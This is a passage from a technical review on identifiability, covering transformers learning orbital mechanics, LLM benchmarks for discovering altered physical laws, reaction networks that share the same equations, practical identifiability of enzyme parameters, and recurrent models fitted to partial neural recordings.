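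On the board game Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it groups boards by what its training task required.

The Othello results also show that a model can have the information and still score low. A transformer with no Othello training scored as well as the pretrained one on R-IB (0.71) and better on D-IB (0.84). Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both to identify which colour had more tiles, the pretrained model reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. The pretrained model had evidently learned a good deal about the board that the probe, which used 100 examples, did not detect.

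For orbits, the labels were linear functions of six numbers: the planet's relative position and velocity, and the two masses. The model often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states. The unknown planet masses are unlikely to explain this unless the researchers rescaled the six numbers, since the masses are below 0.001 while the positions run into the tens. The model's poor performance is surprising because the labels depend heavily on position, which the model receives as input.

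### Tokens and accumulating errors

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues offer an explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The transformer receives each of the 7,000 bins as a separate token with its own list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. Neighbouring bins are therefore as unrelated as distant ones at first, and the model has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

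The researchers examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the directions in its token embeddings that best matched the true coordinates. The best match had an R² of only about 0.86. Plotted along these directions, a circular orbit becomes four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. The force law depends on the distance r, which a model cannot easily compute from such inaccurate coordinates.

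The qualifier "easily" is necessary because this search finds only linear maps. The model predicts the next bin very accurately, so it must distinguish neighbouring bins, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could store a better map in a nonlinear form. Their finding fits the probe results well, since fine-tuning on 100 examples will mostly pick up easily accessible information.

In smaller experiments on sine waves, the map improved with more training data and fewer bins. The fitted relation was 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33), where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. By this formula, if the number of bins doubles, the model needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

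Binning the positions also makes the acceleration harder to detect. In one week, the sun's pull bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 AU, roughly one bin. For a planet at 10 AU, the bend is about a hundredth of a bin, so three successive weekly positions contain almost no information about the force. A model has to compare positions further apart, and in six months the Earth moves to the opposite side of the sun. Binned data therefore favour methods that use a long stretch of the orbit.

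A model given the coordinates as plain numbers doesn't need to learn a map, but its errors accumulate because it extends an orbit by treating each prediction as the next input. The predicted planet often falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues reduced this accumulation by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to cope with imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better than bins at every training set size they tried. Without noise, bins could work better when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

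### Two positions or a hundred

Better inputs alone did not lead the transformers to learn Newton's law. The remaining factor was context length, the number of past positions the model can use. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simple dataset with one planet per system, the same sun in every system, and 100 positions per orbit. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover either the force and its components or the parameters of an ellipse from the models' internal activity.

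| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The unexplained part of the force is 10% with the long context, compared with 0.1% with the short one. At intermediate lengths, the models shifted gradually from one pattern to the other.

With two positions, the natural way to predict the third is

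next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² GM × current/r³,

where "current" and "previous" are position vectors, Δt is the time between positions, and M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A model that omits the pull predicts that the planet flies off along the tangent.

A longer window makes it possible to use geometry instead. Every point (x, y) on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

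r = p − ax − by,

where p, a and b are constants that fix the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. Each recorded position gives one equation for these three unknowns, so two positions are not enough and three usually are. The model can then continue along the curve, using the earlier positions to judge the speed. Two positions do determine the ellipse for someone who also knows the strength of the sun's pull, but that person is already using Newton's law.

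The geometric method also handles errors better. If each position has an error of size σ, the straight-line part of the first formula has an error of √5σ. That is about 0.22 when σ is 0.1, the noise level that worked well in training, while the pull moves a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 per step in this dataset. With the geometric method, a hundred positions give a hundred equations for three unknowns, so much of the error averages out. The models with longer contexts predicted the orbits more accurately, so anyone who chose between the models by functional accuracy would have picked the ellipse fitter.

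The observations were the same in both cases, but the longer window widened the class of rules the model could learn, since a context of two positions excludes every method that needs a third.

The two methods also agree about every undisturbed orbit, because Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses. They differ when something knocks the planet off course. A window of 100 positions that spans the knock contains pieces of two ellipses, and a curve fitted to all of them fits neither. The force method is accurate again as soon as both of its positions come after the knock. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would generalise to situations unlike its training data, and a test with knocked planets would be a simple way to check this.

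The experiment is limited in two ways as evidence about the original model. First, a context of two positions is enough only because every system has the same sun. When stars have different masses, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues, two positions are not enough to determine the strength of the pull, and the model would need at least a third. Second, reading a quantity from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it. One could test this by altering the internal force variable and checking whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

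Still, the learner moved from ellipses to forces because its design changed, with no new observations. Similarly, in Guo and Liu's work on cellular automata, laying out the same evidence differently turned failure into near-perfect success. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### Language models that have to state the law

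Most of the language models' force predictions were also poor, even though Newton's law appears many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of those times, and asked for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. Within one system the masses are constant, so the force is c/r² and a single labelled point fixes c.

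Those models date from 2025, and their successors are much stronger at physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) finds that leading models now solve well-defined, textbook-style questions almost perfectly. The law is usually known in such questions, but several benchmarks test the inverse problem, where the model must infer the law.

The most widely used benchmark is *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. It alters known laws so that models cannot simply recite them. One altered law of gravitation replaces r² with r^1.5, so a planet four times as far out would take 5.7 times as long to complete an orbit. The model chooses its own experiments and submits a formula.

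Researchers score the formula by its numerical error and by "symbolic accuracy", which requires the right form but accepts different fitted constants. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that symbolic accuracy is stricter, because a formula with the wrong form can still be a close approximation. It is also closer to a test of exact recovery. The best system in 2025 reached 31.5% symbolic accuracy on *LLM-SRBench*, an earlier benchmark with fixed data.

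The average error and the share of laws recovered can change almost independently. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of organising a model's work on NewtonBench. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, a plain loop of reasoning and experiments recovered 66.5% of the laws. When the model had to try to refute its hypothesis before submitting it, the average error fell from 0.57 to 0.41, but recovery stayed at 66.5%. The paper's own method, which keeps a record of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, reduced the error to 0.18 and raised recovery to 72.1%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same method raised recovery from 37.7% to 53.0%, while the error fell by only a quarter.

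*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) reports a similar gap with the older GPT-4.1. Its procedure cut the error to about a quarter of its previous value but raised recovery only from 37.5% to 43.1%. The paper also reports that the error measure ignores signs, so a repulsion scores the same as an equally strong attraction, and that it can skip missing predictions. One submission gave predictions at only 770 of 4,259 test points, yet its score looked ordinary.

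*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to the orbit experiments. A model releases particles in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces, observes their trajectories, and submits a program that predicts them, along with a written explanation. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, 0.002 against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude had a slightly higher explanation score (0.61 against 0.59), a difference within the margin of error. The two scores diverged more clearly in later tests by Yu and colleagues. Their method cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of its previous value, while its explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

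Even the strongest models in Wiemann and colleagues' tests failed on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles, mainly because they ran too few experiments. The observations in those cases may have been consistent with several laws, but the failure is still attributable to the learner because it chose which observations to make.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 118 problems from research papers and added new terms to the published formulas. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of cases, the best result among fourteen models. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, all fourteen found the published part of the formula but missed the added part. GPT-6's success at recovering a hidden law was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how well its formulas fitted real data on the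 same problem.

Models do worse when they aren't told there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a simulated room where one law of physics was altered, and let them explore without a task. GPT-6 Astra stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%.

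*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both exact recovery and prediction for some of the newest models. The prediction score is 1 for perfect predictions on new inputs and 0.5 when the average error equals the permitted tolerance. In the tests below, each model received four preset observations and no list of candidate laws.

| Laws to be found | GPT-6 Astra: exact recovery | GPT-6 Astra: prediction score | GPT-5.6 Sol: exact recovery | GPT-5.6 Sol: prediction score |
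|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical laws | 66.7% | 0.999 | 65.0% | 0.998 |
| Altered classical laws | 0% | 0.444 | 0% | 0.449 |
| Laws from 2026 papers | 20.8% | 0.912 | 20.8% | 0.752 |
| Altered laws from 2026 papers | 9.7% | 0.527 | 11.1% | 0.480 |

GPT-6 Astra's predictions on classical laws were almost perfect, yet a third of its formulas differed from the true law. Zhao and colleagues found that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow the true law closely over the tested range. These polynomials are usually not degenerate solutions, because the simulators have no noise and a precise enough comparison would distinguish them from the true law.

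The models are less clearly at fault for the low figures on altered laws, since many formulas fit four points. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments and decide when to stop, its exact recovery rate rose to 16.7% on altered laws from 2026 papers, but only to 1.7% on altered classical laws. It could have collected more evidence in both cases, so familiarity with the original classical laws may have led it to settle on an answer too early.

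Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the model receives both the original and the altered formula and must determine which one applies. In this version, GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the laws from 2026 papers were within tolerance in over 95% of cases after one experiment that it chose itself.

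## Chemical reactions that concentration data cannot tell apart

In chemistry, unlike in the last two sections, a learner can recover the equations exactly and still get the rule wrong. The rule here is a reaction network, a list of reactions with the speed of each, and several networks can have the same equations. *Synergizing Physically Constrained MCMC and Chemical-Informed Gaussian Processes for Reaction Network Discovery* (2026) gives the example of hydrogen bromide, where a short formula may fit the speed at which it forms without revealing the chain of short-lived intermediates that produces it.

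### From reactions to equations

Chemists usually assume mass action, meaning that a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations. If A + B → C has rate constant k, it happens kAB times per unit of time and volume, where A and B stand for concentrations. Each time, it removes one A and one B and adds one C, so it contributes −kAB to dA/dt and dB/dt, and +kAB to dC/dt. Adding the contributions of all the reactions gives the network's equations.

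When two A molecules have to meet, the rate is kA². Compare two reactions of this kind:

- 2A → A, with k = 0.2 (two molecules meet and one is lost)
- 2A → nothing, with k = 0.1 (two molecules meet and both are lost)

One reaction happens twice as often but removes half as many molecules each time, so both give

dA/dt = −0.2A².

From a starting concentration of 10, both predict 10/(1 + 0.2 × 10 × 5) ≈ 0.91 at time 5. They agree at every other time and from every other starting concentration. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the circular trajectory, where a recording from a new radius ruled out each rival.

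Measuring what A turns into may not help either. If the reactions are 2A → A + B and 2A → 2B, with the same constants as before, B increases at a rate of 0.2A² in both cases.

Counting individual molecules can distinguish the two reactions. Starting from ten molecules, the reaction that removes two at a time goes through 8, 6, 4 and 2 and ends at 0. The other removes one at a time and stops at 1, because it needs two molecules to proceed. A single reliable count of 9 or 7 is therefore enough to identify the second reaction.

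### When networks share their equations

Craciun and Pantea (2008), in *Identifiability of chemical reaction networks*, worked out the general conditions under which different sets of reactions produce the same concentration data. They treat each reaction as an arrow from its source, the molecules it consumes, to the molecules it produces. For each source, the equations contain only the sum of its arrows, weighted by their rate constants, so different sets of arrows with the same sum give the same equations.

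In one of their examples, a substance A₀ breaks down into A₁, A₂ and A₃. With the rate constants they chose, 18 molecules of A₀ break down as follows on average:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 4 become A₁ + A₂, 3 become 2A₁, 11 become 2A₃ | 10 become A₁ + A₃, 2 become 2A₂, 6 become 2A₃ |
| A₁ produced | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
| A₂ produced | 4 | 4 |
| A₃ produced | 22 | 10 + 12 = 22 |

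A₀ also disappears at the same rate in both networks, so all four concentrations agree at all times.

Craciun and Pantea call two networks confoundable if some choice of rate constants gives them the same equations. They prove that this happens exactly when the networks have the same sources and, for every source, some positively weighted sum of one network's arrows from that source equals some positively weighted sum of the other's.

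Szederkényi (2009), in *Comment on "Identifiability of chemical reaction networks"*, showed that two networks can have the same equations even if their reactions start from different sources (the molecules on the left of the arrow). For example, A → 2A and A → nothing cancel if their rate constants are equal. Adding both to a network that contains only 2A → A introduces a new source, A, but leaves the equation for A's concentration unchanged.

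Even when the reactions are known, concentration data may not determine their rate constants. Suppose A₀ can become 2A₁, A₁ + A₂ or 2A₂. Rate constants of 3, 3 and 3 give the same equations for the concentrations as 4, 1 and 4, because turning one molecule of A₀ into 2A₁ and another into 2A₂ has the same effect as turning both into A₁ + A₂. Craciun and Pantea prove that the equations determine the constants if and only if, for each combination of reactants, the vectors of changes in molecule counts from its reactions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

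Ambiguity is hard to avoid when the list of possible reactions is long. With three substances and one or two molecules on each side, there are nine possible sources and 72 possible reactions. The three equations have at most 27 coefficients, one for each source in each equation, which is generally too few to determine 72 rate constants.

### What fluctuations and counts add

The equations describe averages over very many molecules. With fewer molecules, the concentration also fluctuates, and the fluctuations depend on how many molecules each reaction adds or removes. A reaction that changes the count by z and happens λ times per unit of time adds z²λ to the variance per unit of time. For 2A → A this is 1² × 0.2A² = 0.2A², and for 2A → nothing it is 2² × 0.1A² = 0.4A². The average declines in the same way for both reactions, but 2A → nothing adds variance twice as fast.

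*Identifiability of Stochastically Modelled Reaction Networks* (Enciso, Erban and Kim, 2020) gives a similar example in which molecules arrive either one at a time or, a quarter as often, in groups of four. In both cases they disappear one by one. The average number of molecules settles at 1 either way, but the variance settles at 1 for single arrivals and 2.5 for groups of four.

Fluctuations also distinguish the two networks for A₀. In Network 1, A₁ and A₂ are sometimes produced together, so their fluctuations are correlated, while no reaction in Network 2 produces both. Faul, Hoessly and Xia (2025), in *Identifiability of SDEs for reaction networks*, prove that the two networks have different fluctuations whatever their rate constants.

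They also show that fluctuations are not always enough. Suppose molecules arrive in batches of one, two and three and disappear one by one:

| | Batches of 1 | Batches of 2 | Batches of 3 | Average arrivals | Variance added by arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of rates | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 + 18 = 26 |
| Second set of rates | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 16 + 9 = 26 |

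The two sets of rates are indistinguishable in the approximation that Faul and colleagues study, which replaces individual jumps with continuous random noise. An observer who sees individual jumps can tell the two sets apart, because batches of three arrive twice as often with the first set.

Enciso and colleagues prove that if no reaction consumes more than two molecules, the rates of all possible jumps from all states with at most two molecules determine the network and its rate constants. The proof starts with the empty state, where only reactions that consume nothing can happen. Once those are known, any additional jumps from a state with one molecule must come from reactions that consume that molecule. The same reasoning then applies to states with two molecules.

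These measurements are realistic only when there are few molecules. A count of N molecules typically fluctuates by about √N, which is 10% for 100 molecules in a cell but one part in a billion for 10¹⁸ molecules in a flask.

### Testing a model before taking data

Richard Bellman and Karl Åström gave the problem a general name in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970). They asked how much one can learn about the inside of a system from its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would determine its internal connections uniquely. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free measurements of the chosen quantities would determine its value. Identifiability depends on the model and on what one measures, so researchers can test it before they have any data.

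One way to run the test is to eliminate everything that nobody will measure, and then check whether the coefficients of the remaining equation determine the parameters. Take A → B → C with rate constants k₁ and k₂, and suppose that only B is measured. Mass action gives

A′ = −k₁A, B′ = k₁A − k₂B.

Differentiating the equation for B and substituting for A leaves

B″ + (k₁ + k₂)B′ + k₁k₂B = 0.

Perfect data on B therefore determine the sum and the product of the constants, but not which constant belongs to which reaction. Three units of A with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 3 produce the same curve for B as one unit of A with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1. Measuring the starting amount of A removes the ambiguity. For larger models, researchers do the elimination with software such as DAISY, which *Joining and decomposing reaction networks* (2018) mentions.

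The answer can also depend on how many experiments the definition allows. *Identifiability from a few species for a class of biochemical reaction networks* (2018) notes that some researchers allow a single experiment and others as many starting conditions as they need. To see the difference, compare A → B at rate constant 2 with a network of two reactions, 2A → A + B and A + B → 2B, each at rate constant 1. The two-reaction network gives

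dA/dt = −A² − AB = −A(A + B).

Neither network changes the total A + B. If the total is 2, both give dA/dt = −2A, so no experiment with that total can tell them apart. If the total is 4, A disappears twice as fast in the two-reaction network as in the other. Taking the same kind of measurement from a starting condition with a different total is therefore enough to distinguish them.

### When noise hides the difference

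A structurally identifiable parameter can still be impossible to estimate from real data. Many enzymes convert a substance at concentration S at the rate

v = V·S/(K + S),

where V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half of it. Noise-free rates at two different concentrations determine both parameters.

At S = 1, the rate is 0.0990 with V = 10 and K = 100, and 0.0995 with V = 20 and K = 200, a difference of 0.5%. The rates are similar because the rate is close to (V/K)S when S is much smaller than K, and V/K is 0.1 for both pairs. At S = 200, the rates are 6.7 and 10, so the first pair's rate is a third lower.

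If each measurement has an error of 5%, averaging about 400 measurements at S = 1 reduces the error to half the difference between the pairs' rates. At S = 200, one measurement is usually enough to distinguish the pairs. Repeated measurements at S = 1 alone cannot determine V and K, because V = 20 and K = 201 give exactly the same rate there as V = 10 and K = 100.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the available data, with their noise and gaps, determine it with useful precision. The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. With 5% errors, a few measurements of the enzyme at S = 1 leave both pairs in the consistent set.

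### The profile likelihood

The profile likelihood is a common test of practical identifiability. To test K, one

1. fixes K at some value,
2. adjusts all the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible,
3. records the remaining misfit, and
4. repeats this for other values of K.

The profile is χ²(K) = min over V of χ²(V, K), where χ² is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. The values of K for which χ²(K) is within 3.84 of its minimum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

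A test of whether the data determine K must let the other parameters readjust. If V stays at 10, doubling K halves the rate at low concentrations, so K looks well determined. But most of the misfit disappears if V can double too.

According to *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, a parameter is structurally unidentifiable if its profile is flat and practically unidentifiable if its profile is shallow. *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning* also classifies a parameter as practically unidentifiable if its profile rises on one side and levels off on the other.

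The enzyme's profile is one-sided in this way. Suppose the true values are V = 10 and K = 100, and each measurement has a 5% error. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the measured rates happen to fall exactly on the true curve.

| Measurements | 95% interval for K |
|---|---|
| One each at S = 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 37 to infinity |
| Ten each at S = 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 66 to 192 |
| One each at S = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 200 | 84 to 119 |

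With the original four measurements, the misfit never exceeds 1.8 however large K becomes, so the interval for K has no upper limit. One extra measurement at a high concentration narrows the interval more than 36 extra measurements at low concentrations do.

### Sloppy parameters

Large biological models often have dozens of parameters that trade off against one another as V and K do. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models. They found that each model's behaviour was very sensitive to a few combinations of parameters and very insensitive to many others, with the sensitivities spread over many orders of magnitude. They call such models "sloppy". The developers of one earlier sloppy model had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments.

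The four low-concentration measurements of the enzyme are a small example of the pattern. For parameter changes of equal size on a logarithmic scale, the misfit is about 3,700 times as sensitive to changing V/K as to raising V and K together.

Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that fits to time series will leave many parameters imprecise even with plenty of data, and that measuring parameters directly is inefficient unless the measurements are both very precise and complete. For the enzyme, a perfect measurement of V would not be enough to predict the rate at low concentrations, because the rate there also depends on K.

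The strength of the pattern depends on the experiments as well as the model. Adding the measurement at S = 200 reduces the enzyme's ratio from about 3,700 to about 47. "Universally sloppy" is therefore too strong if it means no experiments could determine the parameters. The survey is better evidence about the kind of data biologists usually collect. Real data can leave most of a model undetermined. In a model of the central metabolism of *E. coli*, *On The Identifiability Of Metabolic Network Models* found that only 37 of 100 parameters and 4 of 31 reactions could be identified from a state-of-the-art dataset.

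*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), by several of the same researchers, argues that parameter values are generally of little interest in biology and that modellers should calculate the uncertainty of their predictions instead. If every parameter set that fits the data gives the same prediction, an experiment can test that prediction even though the parameters are unknown. The parameter sets that fit the enzyme data agree on its rate at S = 3 but not at S = 200.

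### Networks inferred by learned models

Three studies from 2026 infer reaction networks from concentrations, and they treat equivalent networks differently.

Reyes-Velázquez and Güttel (2026), in *Integral chemical reaction neural networks*, train a neural network in which each unit represents one reaction. The unit's weights give how many molecules of each substance the reaction consumes, the net change it causes, and the logarithm of its rate constant. The unit outputs the reaction's mass-action rate, so a chemist can read the trained network as a list of reactions.

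They show that this list can be wrong even if the fit is perfect. In one of their test systems, a catalyst binds a molecule of A and then either releases it unchanged or converts it into a product, P. Suppose the rate constants are 1 for release and 3 for conversion. A single reaction with rate constant 4, which turns the bound catalyst into free catalyst plus 0.25 A and 0.75 P, gives exactly the same equations. The neural network can return this merged reaction because its weights don't have to be whole numbers.

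Requiring whole numbers of molecules would exclude the merged reaction but not Craciun and Pantea's alternative networks, which already meet that requirement. Reyes-Velázquez and Güttel warn that low error alone is not evidence of a correct mechanism. They examined equivalence in theory, but for their experiments they reported error and running time, not how often the method found the true network.

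In *Data-driven discovery of chemical reaction networks*, Reyes-Velazquez, Güttel and colleagues (2026) first use SINDy, the regression method from the section on differential equations, to find the equations, and then search for a network that produces them. For a standard test system with four substances, one attempt returned a network with the right equations for two of the substances but the wrong reactions. Changing an assumption about which substances could act as reactants gave the true network. The researchers could recognise it because they had simulated the data themselves. A chemist studying an unknown reaction would need some other reason to choose that assumption.

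Esquivel, Campos-Gonzalez-Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks*, use a neural network to assign a probability to each of several candidate mechanisms and a range of plausible values to each rate constant. They trained it on simulated catalytic reactions with three candidate mechanisms. Each input contained the concentrations of the starting material and the product at 20 time points, from four experiments with different amounts of catalyst.

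The network gave the true mechanism the highest probability in 94% of 3,000 simulated tests, and in 92% when its only input was the product concentration at 10 time points. With product data alone, it mainly confused two mechanisms whose product curves differ noticeably only early in the reaction. Its probabilities were well calibrated. The data left some rate constants almost undetermined, and the network correctly gave them wide ranges.

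This accuracy shows that the three candidates are usually distinguishable, since no method could reliably separate candidates with identical equations. Networks outside the list might also fit the data. The main text reports no search for equivalent ones, and Esquivel and colleagues acknowledge that if the true mechanism is missing from the list, the model has to divide the probability among wrong ones.

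They then applied the method to laboratory data on an unwanted side reaction, from three experiments with eight measurements of the product in each. The model assigned a 92% probability to a mechanism in which an inhibitor deactivates the catalyst, but its estimates of most of the rate constants had wide ranges.

### Another measurement or other conditions

Wide ranges alone do not show whether a chemist should measure something else or run the same measurement under other conditions. The chemist can find out by simulating the proposed experiment without noise and recalculating the profile likelihood. If a parameter's profile is still flat, repeating the experiment more precisely will not help.

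The next step is to simulate different starting conditions. Changing the total is enough to distinguish the networks that agree only when A + B = 2. Reyes-Velazquez and colleagues recovered the catalyst's equations this way, by combining six or more simulated runs with different starting amounts. But 2A → A and 2A → nothing give the same curve as each other from any starting concentration, so the chemist has to measure something else, such as molecule counts or fluctuations.

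If the noise-free profile has a clear minimum, the problem is noise, and the simulation can show which conditions would reduce the uncertainty most. For the enzyme, those conditions are high concentrations.

Esquivel and colleagues attribute the wide ranges in their laboratory example to measuring only the product. Before anyone repeats the laboratory work, they could test this by adding a second substance to the simulated data and checking whether the ranges narrow.

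## Neural circuit models fitted to recordings of some of the neurons

Consider two variables that drive each other:

x′ = ay, y′ = −x/a,

where a can be any number except 0. Suppose that an instrument records x but not y. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives x″ = −x, which doesn't contain a. The recording therefore depends only on x's starting value and its initial rate of change, which is a times y's starting value. If a is 1 and y starts at 1, x follows the same curve as if a is 2 and y starts at 0.5. Nobody knows where y started, so every nonzero a fits, and recording x for longer never reveals it. In the previous section's terms, a is structurally unidentifiable from x alone.

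An experimenter can find a by pushing y by a known amount. Suddenly raising y by 0.1 makes x′ jump by 0.1a, which is 0.1 if a is 1 and 0.2 if a is 2. The experimenter must know the size of the push in y's units, because with a push of unknown size p they can find only the product ap.

If y is just a bookkeeping variable, changing a only changes y's units. But if y is the activity of a real neuron, a is the strength of its effect on x, and predicting what happens when that neuron is silenced requires knowing a. Neuroscientists have this problem on a much larger scale. They can now record tens of thousands of neurons at once, but these are a tiny fraction of most circuits in the cortex.

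### Reading a mechanism off a trained network

A common way to study a circuit is to train a recurrent neural network, a set of simulated neurons that influence one another over time, to reproduce the recorded activity. A simple version follows the equation

τz′ = −z + Jz + bu,

where z lists the neurons' activities, J is the table of connection weights, u is an outside signal, and b gives the strength with which the signal reaches each neuron. Without input, a neuron's activity fades with time constant τ, meaning that it falls to about 37% in that time. Researchers adjust the weights until the network matches the recording. They then look for states where its activity comes to rest or changes slowly, and treat these as hypotheses about the brain.

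One structure neuroscientists look for is a line attractor, a line of resting states that can store a quantity as a position along it. They have proposed line attractors as the basis of working memory, decision-making and aggression.

A line attractor and a feedforward chain can both keep a running total of a signal. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to offset its decay. In a chain, each stage passes its activity to the next and then decays, so a chain of D stages, each with time constant τ, can hold a signal for about Dτ.

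The eigenvalues of J distinguish the two circuits. If the connections turn a pattern of activity into λ times itself, λ is an eigenvalue, and the pattern fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. A line attractor has one eigenvalue at or very near 1 (0.99 gives a time constant of 100τ), whereas all the eigenvalues of a chain are 0.

### Chains that look like line attractors

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether fitted models can tell a line attractor from a chain. They simulated each circuit as a "teacher" network of 500 neurons; the chain had some extra connections to its last stage. They then recorded 25 of the neurons (5%) and fitted a "student" model to the recording. The student was a linear model with five hidden variables and received the same input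 signal as the teacher.

Both students matched the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. The researchers used a score from an earlier study of aggression, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants. In that study, a score above 1 counted as an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. In the real chain, all the time constants are equal, so the score is 0.

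The error can be worked out exactly when random noise drives the teacher and the student contains only the recorded neurons. Qian and colleagues show that with an unlimited recording, and almost no penalty on large weights, the student's weights are

A = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ)⁻¹,

where B is the teacher's table of weights, S contains the covariances of its neurons' activities, and P selects the recorded neurons. If every neuron is recorded, this reduces to A = B and the student is correct.

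In the smallest example, neuron 2 excites neuron 1, neither excites itself, and only neuron 1 is recorded. The student has one neuron, which can connect only to itself. The formula divides the covariance of the two neurons (1/4, in suitable units) by the variance of neuron 1 (3/4), so the student gets a self-connection of 1/3. Neuron 2's activity fades gradually and keeps driving neuron 1, so neuron 1 appears to sustain itself in the recording.

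Applying the same formula to longer chains, with only the last neuron recorded, gives:

| Neurons in the chain | Student's self-connection | Student's time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5τ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3τ |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 35.7τ |

The true self-connection is 0 in every row. More data of the same kind will not correct the false self-connection, because the formula already describes an unlimited recording. With more than one recorded neuron, the false self-connection appears on the neuron that receives input from the hidden part of the chain. Qian and colleagues prove that for a student of fixed size, the largest eigenvalue approaches 1 as the chain grows, while the others approach 0.

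When the teacher is a line attractor with symmetric connections, the student usually recovers it, even from 5% of the neurons. But the student can also learn a line attractor when the teacher is a chain, so a fitted line attractor is weak evidence for a real one.

Other circuits caused similar errors. Two teachers had weight matrices built from only two or three patterns, again with all eigenvalues at 0. Students fitted to 5% of these teachers' neurons acquired one slow direction in the first case and two in the second, which an analyst would interpret as a line attractor and a plane attractor. In nonlinear networks, students fitted to 5% or 10% of the neurons developed self-sustaining oscillations that the teacher did not have. Four fitting methods all gave the wrong attractor structure.

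### Too small a model, or too many that fit?

Strictly speaking, the one-neuron student is not a degenerate solution, because a perfect recording would rule it out. In the two-neuron example, the correlation between neuron 1's activity at two times separated by t (in units of τ) is (1 + t/3)e^(−t), while the student predicts e^(−2t/3). At t = 1 these are 0.49 and 0.51, and at t = 3 they are 0.10 and 0.14. A short or noisy recording could easily fail to show the difference. The student is wrong because its rule class contains only one-neuron networks, while the true rule needs two neurons.

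Adding hidden neurons to the student widens the class of models it can represent, but Qian and colleagues found that the errors persisted in nonlinear students with 200 extra neurons. In practice, though, researchers often choose the smallest number of hidden variables that accounts for enough of the variance in the recording. Qian and colleagues calculate that this procedure would give at most two hidden variables for their integrator circuits, and a chain of two stages cannot hold a memory for long. A model that small can match a slow recording only if it has an eigenvalue near 1.

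If a model has enough hidden variables, one can rescale or mix them and adjust the weights without changing the recorded activity, as in the opening example. In a linear network, these changes preserve the eigenvalues, so perfect data could still distinguish a chain from a line attractor, provided every hidden pattern affects the recorded neurons. The data would not determine the connections between individual hidden neurons.

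Unrecorded inputs cause a further ambiguity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (2023) fitted a model of the motor cortex in which both the connections and the outside inputs could vary. Because a different input can offset weak internal connections, a large range of connection strengths fitted about equally well, from no connections within the circuit to strong connections between neurons that prefer similar directions of movement.

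### Errors when every neuron is recorded

Recording every neuron would remove the hidden variables, but it would not guarantee the right connections. Suppose neuron A drives B and C, which aren't connected to each other. B and C will be correlated, and a good method should attribute this to A. Now let the activity of B and of C each equal A² plus its own random noise, and fit the linear model

B = pA + qC + constant.

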